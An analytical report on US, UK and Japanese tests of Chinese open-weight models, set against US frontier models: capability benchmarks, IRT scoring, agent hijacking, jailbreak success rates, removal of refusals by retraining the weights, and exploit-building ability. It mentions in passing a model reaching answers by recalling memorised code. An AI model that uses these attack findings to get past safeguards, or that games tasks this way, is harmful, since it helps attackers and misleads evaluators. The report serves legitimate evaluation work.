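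Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand, who track downloads for their ATOM Project, got very different totals from CAISI's. They leave out compressed copies of models and older kinds of models such as GPT-2, whose downloads explain why OpenAI came first in CAISI's count. They also remove sudden spikes, some above 10 million downloads. CAISI later reported that, a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as R1 at the same age and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, which implies that gpt-oss had at least twice as many as R1.

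### Criticisms of the design

Hartford calls the private benchmarks secret tests that nobody can reproduce. This is a fair complaint about those benchmarks, since readers have to trust CAISI's questions and scoring, but it doesn't apply to the whole evaluation. Anyone with enough computing power can run SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA or Cybench on DeepSeek's weights, and CAISI has described the two mathematics tests in the table as its own public benchmarks. It also published its improvements to AgentDojo. The largest gap in the table, in hacking ability, appears on two public benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. Private questions also have an advantage, because a developer cannot train a model on them, even by accident.

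A more difficult problem is that CAISI compared DeepSeek's bare weights with hosted commercial products. When it sent a malicious request to GPT-5 or Opus 4, a separate filter may have helped to block it. The 94% and 8% figures therefore don't measure how much better OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to refuse. The comparison is still useful to a company deciding which model to build on, because DeepSeek's downloadable weights come without filters. People using DeepSeek's own app might have seen a different refusal rate.

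Results for gpt-oss could in principle separate the two effects, because it is also an open-weight model. Hartford calls the larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but doesn't give a rate. NIST's 8% is an average for the US reference models. If that average includes gpt-oss, then gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, which would be the figure if all four models were included and the other three never complied. In that case, a lack of filters cannot explain most of the gap between 8% and 94%. If the average covers only the closed models, the objection stands.

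CAISI compared DeepSeek with one other open model, gpt-oss, although Hartford writes that it compared DeepSeek with none. One model is still a small sample. Meta's Llama and Mistral's models, which Hartford lists as missing, would have been a good test of whether open models in general have weaker safeguards. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the security gap is specific to DeepSeek or to Chinese developers.

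Hartford also complains that CAISI left out early US models, which might have been just as easy to manipulate. CAISI's own January experiments suggest that this is partly right about hijacking. Its best tailored attack hijacked an October 2024 Claude model 81% of the time, although AgentDojo's developers had found that model to be among the most resistant. The rate isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's, because the testers had designed those attacks to beat Claude. Still, it suggests that DeepSeek's weakness has more to do with a delay in adopting defenses than with anything peculiar to its models.

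Hartford is also right that the evaluation found no backdoors or spyware in the weights, as NIST listed none among its findings. Hartford suggests running a DeepSeek model locally and watching the network to check that it sends nothing. That would address a worry about data going to China, but not the hijacking results, because an agent with access to a user's email can follow an attacker's instructions wherever its weights are stored.

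## Government capability tests of Kimi models and DeepSeek V4

CAISI followed its DeepSeek evaluation with a much shorter one of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on November 6, 2025. It published the results on December 12 and used the same eight benchmarks for which it gave DeepSeek's scores. The table shows K2 Thinking's score on each benchmark and the differences, in percentage points, from V3.1's score and from the better of GPT-5's and Opus 4's.

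| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | Against V3.1 | Against the better US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 50.5 | +13.8 | −16.2 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0 | 0 | −33.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | +1.4 | −10.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.3 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 83.2 | +1.0 | −4.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 83.8 | +4.5 | −3.1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | +6.9 | +1.3 |
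| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | +6.7 | −7.6 |

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The average gain is about four points, and 40% of it comes from CVE-Bench, one of the two hacking tests. On the other, Cybench, K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1. The model could be called level with the best US models or far behind them, depending on the test, and CAISI gave no method for combining the results.

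Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. K2 Thinking scored 145.1 and V3.1 scored 138.5. Epoch AI says the best models' scores have been rising by about 14 points a year, so the difference equals nearly six months of progress at the frontier. That seems like more than a modest improvement, although the two models' confidence intervals overlap slightly.

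CAISI also repeated its political test, this time in four languages. When asked in Chinese, K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, so these figures are not comparable with those for V3.1.

### Putting every model on one scale

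By the time CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it could combine its benchmarks using an adapted version of item response theory (IRT), the method Fithian used to reanalyze METR's data (CAISI, 2026). IRT was originally a tool for exams, and CAISI's version treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

Each model has an unknown ability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

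P = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if one unit lower, 27%. CAISI fits θ and δ to the models' successes and failures on all the tasks. Adding the same number to every θ and every δ would not change the predictions, so only the differences between these values are meaningful.

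The comparison between two models is simplest in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task makes δ drop out, so the ratio is the same for every task, easy or hard. CAISI reports ability on a stretched scale, like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points means tenfold odds:

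ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400).

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold increase in the probability of success. That can't be right, because a model that already succeeds half the time can at most double its probability of success.

CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. GPT-5.5's success rate would be about 61% on a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and 99% on an easier one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time.

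The factor of 14 is hard to guess from the benchmark scores themselves because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. On PortBench, one of CAISI's software tests, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 44%, an odds ratio of only about 4.5. Suppose V4 solves half the tasks in a benchmark 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would average 80%, and the odds ratio between the two averages would be only four.

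CAISI also had to keep large benchmarks from outweighing small ones, since its main set of hacking challenges has 285 tasks and OTIS-AIME has 30. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. This rule is reasonable, but it makes a benchmark that is alone in its domain count three times as much as one that shares its domain with two others.

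### DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, and CAISI published its results a week later. CAISI ran the weights on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check the setup. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on each of the nine benchmarks CAISI reported, with the combined score at the bottom.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
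|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
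| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's own benchmark results made V4 look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

In the main comparison table of DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 beats Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 benchmarks with a score for both, and most of its losses are by less than three points. It beats GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17 and ties on one. But DeepSeek wrote that V4's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4 approached the level of Opus 4.5, then five months old. The developer's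 estimate of the lag was therefore three to six months and the tester's was eight, a considerably smaller difference than between two months and eight.

It also didn't come mainly from DeepSeek reporting scores that CAISI couldn't reproduce. Two benchmarks appear in both sets of results. On GPQA, DeepSeek reported 90.1% and CAISI measured 90%. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in DeepSeek's table and 79% in CAISI's, so V4 went from nearly level with it to five points behind. DeepSeek used its own agent software, with up to 500 steps per task, whereas CAISI used a standard agent and a cap of 500,000 weighted tokens. DeepSeek may have trained V4 to work well with its own software, or V4 may need more tokens to finish. Either would explain why CAISI's setup lowered V4's score more, but the effect is small compared with the gaps on other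 benchmarks.

Most of V4's deficit comes from three tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of difficult hacking challenges from a training platform built at Arizona State University. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. On these three, V4 averaged 41%, against 56% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. On the other six, V4 averaged 88%, Opus 4.6 87% and GPT-5.5 92%.

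If CAISI had used only those six benchmarks, V4 would have looked level with Opus 4.6, which was 11 weeks old when DeepSeek released V4. DeepSeek's table shows a similar gap. The choice of benchmarks can therefore explain nearly all the difference between a two-month gap and an eight-month one.

### Which choice of benchmarks to trust

CAISI has good arguments for its own set of benchmarks. It committed to them before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek was free to leave out any on which V4 did badly. DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on PortBench, which is unpublished, or on the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which are not public, though a few outside parties may have seen them. The three hard tests also left room for the models' scores to differ. Every model scored above 90% on PUMaC, a mathematics contest, so it can show very little about which is best.

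But fixing a set of benchmarks in advance does not make it neutral. If only the nine benchmarks in the table counted, CAISI's weighting would give half the total weight to the three on which V4 did worst, and a fifth to mathematics, where V4 beat Opus 4.6 on every test. The actual fit covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so the real shares may differ. CAISI also ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the statistical model to estimate the rest of the score. Its chart comparing its own results with DeepSeek's includes only benchmarks on which V4 lagged.

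The table only partly supports the idea that DeepSeek trained V4 for the tests it planned to report. FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests don't appear in DeepSeek's main comparison either, and V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all four. V4 did poorly on hacking, rewriting whole programs and solving unfamiliar puzzles. DeepSeek may have concentrated on the style of problem found in public benchmarks, or V4 may be worse at this kind of work, and CAISI's scores fit both explanations.

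The uneven results are also a problem for the method. CAISI used the simplest form of IRT, which gives each model a single ability score. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4, so it should have about three times V4's odds of solving any given task, yet V4 did better on four of the nine benchmarks. Some of those leads are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a single score cannot show that a model is strong in mathematics but weak in hacking.

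A more general worry is that the method is borrowed from human exams. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers than those exams, and that the test-takers' abilities may be skewed or fall into clusters. CAISI has to estimate each task's difficulty from the results of only 35 models, so the margin of ±28 on V4's score probably understates the total uncertainty. If GPT-5 scores near 800, the best US models gained about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, 28 points is only about two weeks of progress, while changing the benchmarks could move the estimated lag by months.

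Epoch AI makes an independent estimate, also using a form of IRT but with a different mix of tests. In its data of September 1, 2026, V4 Pro scores 149.2, GPT-5.4 mini 149.3, GPT-5 150.0, Opus 4.6 155.0 and GPT-5.5 158.7. This agrees closely with CAISI's ranking and puts V4 just below GPT-5. On Epoch's trend line for the best models, 149.2 corresponds to mid-July 2025, about nine months before V4 came out. V4's confidence interval gives a range of seven and a half to eleven months. So the eight-month figure does not depend on CAISI's unpublished tests, and DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months looks optimistic.

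Other Chinese models may be less far behind than V4, though. On the same index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, both released earlier in April, scored about 151, slightly above V4. Measured against the trend line, K2.6 was between seven and eight months behind. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but one it had not evaluated could be better.

The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch thinks both figures may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. It also found that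 Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes DeepSeek's own estimate as broadly consistent with a seven-month US lead.

V4 did better in CAISI's cost comparison than V3.1 had. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model that performed about as well on public benchmarks without costing much more per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but about a fifth as much for input already stored on its servers, and somewhat less for output. This pricing favors V4 in agent work, where a model rereads the same files many times.

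### Kimi K3's hacking ability

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and claimed that it was comparable to the best US models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). As with V4, the comparison depended heavily on which benchmarks were used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 tested hacking, biology or chemistry.

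Using an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that gives agent and coding tasks 58% of the weight, scaling01 estimated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier. The estimate was 4.4 to 5.3 months using K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI later raised that score to 157.3, but it is still between the scores of the same two US models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the estimate doesn't change.

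UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, which Moonshot had left out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, four days before Moonshot posted the weights. CAISI had been able to download DeepSeek V4 and run any tests it liked, but the K3 testers presumably had to use a service that someone else ran. They wrote that the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had led them to run only a selection of cyber tests, but did not explain what those specifics were. They may have been concerned about confidentiality, since a company hosting a model can read the questions sent to it. Limits on speed or the number of queries could also have made long tests impractical.

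The testers based K3's overall cyber score on just one benchmark, ExploitBench, which covers 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. They scored the other models on more tasks, covering more kinds of hacking. Having fewer tasks makes K3's score less certain. As a rough illustration, if a model passed 32% of equally difficult pass-or-fail tasks, the margin of error on its ability would be about ±114 points on CAISI's scale with 41 tasks, and about ±43 with 285. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so K3's true margin is different, but more tasks would still narrow it. The margin also doesn't account for the kinds of hacking ExploitBench leaves out, and skill at attacking a browser engine may not carry over to tasks such as breaking into a website. UK AISI and CAISI updated the assessment on August 12, after the weights were released, but K3's overall score still comes from ExploitBench alone.

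On that benchmark, K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The leading US models averaged 76%. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the US models are unnamed, so readers cannot work out from the score how many months K3 was behind.

The difference was greatest at the top of the scale, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models achieved it on 20 on average. Bad luck is unlikely to explain K3's result, since a model with even a 7% chance on each task would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Refusals are also unlikely to explain it, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

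The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models.

K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, the best of them in six and seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. An attacker may need only one success, and at a rate of 10%, the chance of at least one in 20 independent attempts is 88%.

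Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulation, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its designers put there. A failed attempt in the simulation only uses up tokens, whereas on a real network it might alert someone. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

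The Decoder offers an explanation for why K3 is weak at hacking despite its strong general scores. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have learned little about advanced hacking from those outputs. This is possible, but the test results are weak evidence for it. CAISI had already found DeepSeek's V3.1 and V4 much further behind in hacking than in mathematics or science. A developer that put less effort into hacking would also produce this pattern.

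K3's lag in months is also less clear than the scores suggest. The Decoder reports that UK AISI had earlier put open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber ability, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, and considers the K3 results consistent with that. If so, K3's lag in hacking could be about the same as its lag on Epoch's general index. The best US models may just have improved so quickly at writing exploits that a lag of a few months now produces a large difference in scores.

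As in the GLM-5.2 capability tests, the US models ran without the filters that their public versions have. K3 could therefore be more useful than the US models, despite its lower score, to someone whose requests those filters would block.

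## Tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

On July 17, 2026, six days before its Kimi K3 assessment came out, CAISI published a much fuller report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, based on work completed on July 8 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 dealt mainly with capability, while this one also covered agent security and safeguards. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which was far better at hacking, and by the end of October at least five outside bodies had published tests of it.

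### GLM-5.2's capabilities

The table gives CAISI's scores in percent. Anthropic announced the Mythos Preview model in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted security teams.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
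| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

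CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though its lead over V4 Pro was tiny except in hacking. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 in hacking. Those models were then six and four months old, respectively. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports consistent results from its own tests, in which GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them.

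Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench, whose tasks Z.ai could not have trained on, it scored 42%, against 60% for the older Opus 4.6. Nine days after the release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described the model's agentic abilities as rivaling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but on ExploitBench it got a little over half their scores.

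### Hijacking and refusals

For the hijacking test, CAISI collected 31 public attacks and tried them on a development set. It then ran fresh scenarios using the best attack for each combination of attacker task (four in all) and entry point (emails, calendar events or documents). None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Ten months earlier, agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 had been 12 times as likely as US ones to follow planted instructions, so a Chinese open-weight developer can evidently fix weak agent security.

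Public attacks are easier to defend against because a developer can train a model against them. CAISI's automated search for tailored attacks gave a less favorable result for GLM-5.2. The model appeared to withstand more rounds of the search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models, which were tested with their filters on. The search covered only one attacker task and one entry point, with five runs.

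GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the jailbreak that worked best on it. Jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it worked through all ten exploit-building tasks without refusing.

The likely reason is that each of the 30 requests states a malicious or unauthorized purpose, while an ExploitBench task simply asks for an exploit, as a security firm might ask an employee. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when a request is not framed as overtly malicious. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such requests would still comply with all ten about 6% of the time. Compliance is also not clearly a defect, because defenders write exploits too, to check whether a flaw matters, though an attacker who leaves out the motive gets the same help.

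In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. The US models again had their filters on, so the gap is weak evidence of which company better trained its model to refuse.

### Why prompts give only a lower bound

CAISI's safeguard results are only a lower bound on misuse because an attacker needs just one method that works. What matters is the success rate of the best method available:

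ease of misuse = the highest s(m) over all methods m,

where s(m) is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under method m. A tester tries some of the methods. The best of those may equal the best of all of them but, sampling error aside, cannot exceed it.

Tests of a closed model may come fairly close to showing what attackers can get it to do, because both testers and attackers can only send it requests, and the developer can fix a weakness once somebody finds it. People who hold a model's weights can also change the model. Refusal is a trained behavior, stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so more training can remove it. Someone running the model on a private machine also has no filter to get past, and the developer can't suspend their account or withdraw the old version.

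According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Anthropic's staff later altered a copy of GLM-5.3, and its refusal rate fell from more than 90% to about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, three public sets of harmful requests. The copy lost almost none of its ability. Testing the original model with prompts would not have revealed any of this. The alteration cost about $4,400 in computing on the first attempt, and other people published altered copies within days of the model's release.

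Such tests still have some use. A casual user may give up after a refusal, and many people use open-weight models through a host or somebody else's product, where they cannot change the weights. Open weights also weaken the hijacking results less than the refusal results, because a hijacker is an outsider who cannot alter the copy the victim is running. The hijacker can still download another copy and practice on it in private for as long as they like.

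### How good GLM-5.3 is at hacking

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai published hacking scores this time. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's. It also gives 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%.

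CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's capabilities, and of how far the model trailed the US frontier, on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI is part of the US government, which wants US companies to stay ahead of China's, so it had some reason to welcome that finding.

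Anthropic's test came out twelve days later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and how well its safeguards would hold. Each model made ten attempts at each of the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of its 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, three times the difference, so these figures alone do not show that either model is better at building exploits.

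Anthropic also drew 100 random tasks from an internal benchmark built on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software for bugs. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Even a 4% success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying, and GLM-5.3 reached it about two months after GLM-5.2 came out.

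GLM-5.3's near-parity with Mythos Preview is consistent with the finding of a four-month lag, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, a little over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview was the oldest Mythos model, and Mythos 5 was already out when Anthropic made the comparison. In CAISI's July comparison with Kimi K3, the leading US models averaged 76% on ExploitBench, compared with the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview.

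Irregular, the private security firm, tested something closer to a whole attack. Its CyScenarioBench uses scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on each other and recover when one fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The model broke into internal services, coordinated actions across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own scripts. AsiaOne compares this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate test that was not identical.

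The difference between three of 13 and nine of ten looks much larger than a four-month gap, perhaps partly because long attacks magnify small differences. In a 20-step scenario that ends at the first failure, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 54% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12%. Irregular's scenarios allow recovery from mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Irregular makes its money from security testing, and Meta is among the developers whose models it tests. It benefits from public concern about AI hacking, whichever company's model causes it.

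All three testers therefore rank GLM-5.3 in roughly the same place, ahead of earlier open-weight models and behind the best closed ones. They differ on the size of the gaps because they measured different things. The measures were a complete exploit for one known flaw, an average score that includes partial credit, and a completed attack on a network. Only the first two come from the same benchmark.

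### Japan's repeat of ExploitBench

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, produced the closest thing to a replication. It ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 itself and published the results on October 30. The following account comes from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

In the institute's first test, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 it had measured for GLM-5.2. In 32 of the 41 tasks, the logs contained no call to the tool that scores an exploit, so any exploit the model had written there received no points. The institute then changed three settings at once. Two controlled whether the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and sent it back at the next step, and the third explicitly specified reasoning mode. With these changes, GLM-5.3 called the tool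 181 times, up from 19, and averaged 8.34 points. GLM-5.2 improved much less with the same changes, to 3.37.

The setup error had thus lowered the model's score by more than nine-tenths. The institute had good reason to suspect the result, since other reports already described GLM-5.3 as strong and the newer model had scored far below the older one. A tester who made the same error without such reports might have published the 0.61 figure. CAISI had avoided this error with GLM-5.2 by using Z.ai's recommended settings, including the one that preserves the model's reasoning.

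The average score on ExploitBench is the best-replicated result for either model. With the settings corrected, different testers' scores are close. For GLM-5.3, the institute's 8.34 points are 52% of the maximum, while Z.ai reported 54% and CAISI about 61%. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the institute made only one, which would explain at least some of the difference. For GLM-5.2, the institute's corrected score was 21.0%, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's July report.

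The evidence for Anthropic's exploit count is weaker but still useful. The institute saw GLM-5.3 reach arbitrary code execution, the highest level, on 7 of 41 tasks. At Anthropic's rate of 12% per attempt, one pass through the benchmark would average five successes, and chance could easily explain the other two. Kimi K3 had reached that level on none of the tasks, and the leading US models had reached it on 20 on average.

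The institute's other comparison, which put GLM-5.3 well ahead of Opus 4.8, is less certain. It used the average for Opus 4.8 that the institute had published on October 2, before correcting the settings for the GLM models. That average was 5.22 points, or 33%, while CAISI had measured Opus 4.8 at 38%. GLM-5.3 would still lead at either score.

The institute estimated the repeat's model fees for all 41 tasks at $679, and the runs took about 74 hours. Many university groups could afford that, but they would still need someone who could spot a faulty setup.

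### Memory, and flaws nobody had published

Anthropic, CAISI and the Japanese institute got similar ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3, but these may overstate how well it can attack software it has never seen. The 41 vulnerabilities and their patches are all public, as are working exploits for some of them, and the model may have been trained on this material. If so, all three results would be inflated in the same way. The Japanese institute acknowledges that it cannot tell whether the model remembered the solutions or worked them out. The institute also ran the exploits against V8 alone, without the sandbox and other defenses of a real browser.

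In a separate test, Irregular found direct evidence that remembering code helps a model find vulnerabilities. It planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what someone has changed, which is easier than recognizing a flaw. In some runs the memory gave an early clue, but in others it only confirmed what the model had already found, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many successes depended on memory. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code this way.

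The best answer to this worry is to test models on undiscovered flaws, and a few such tests exist. Blanco describes one by Anthropic, in which GLM-5.3 found several unknown vulnerabilities in a popular browser's JavaScript engine over one day, with less than an hour of an expert's attention. The model combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files, and Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker. Epoch AI, which does not compete with Z.ai, ran a very similar test with GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes Epoch AI's finding that visiting the page was enough to expose a user's files. Z.ai's own trials with Chinese universities and security firms found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews.

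These cases are demonstrations by skilled people and don't include a success rate, but they show that GLM-5.3 can do more than repeat exploits it has memorized.

### Safeguards, and a competitor as tester

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells models that cost more to run. It withholds its strongest hacking model from the general public, saying that such abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands. Evidence that GLM-5.3 is skilled at hacking and has weak safeguards supports that policy and gives customers a reason to choose Claude. This conflict of interest matters little for the capability findings, because a US agency, a Japanese agency and Z.ai itself all got similar results, but Anthropic's safeguard figures call for more caution.

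Fasano and colleagues report that the three simple techniques they tried got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. Blanco, citing The Decoder, points out that the simulation ran no code. The rates therefore measure how often the model went along with an attack, which might still have failed.

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's, but neither organization repeated Anthropic's measurement, so the exact percentages come only from Anthropic.

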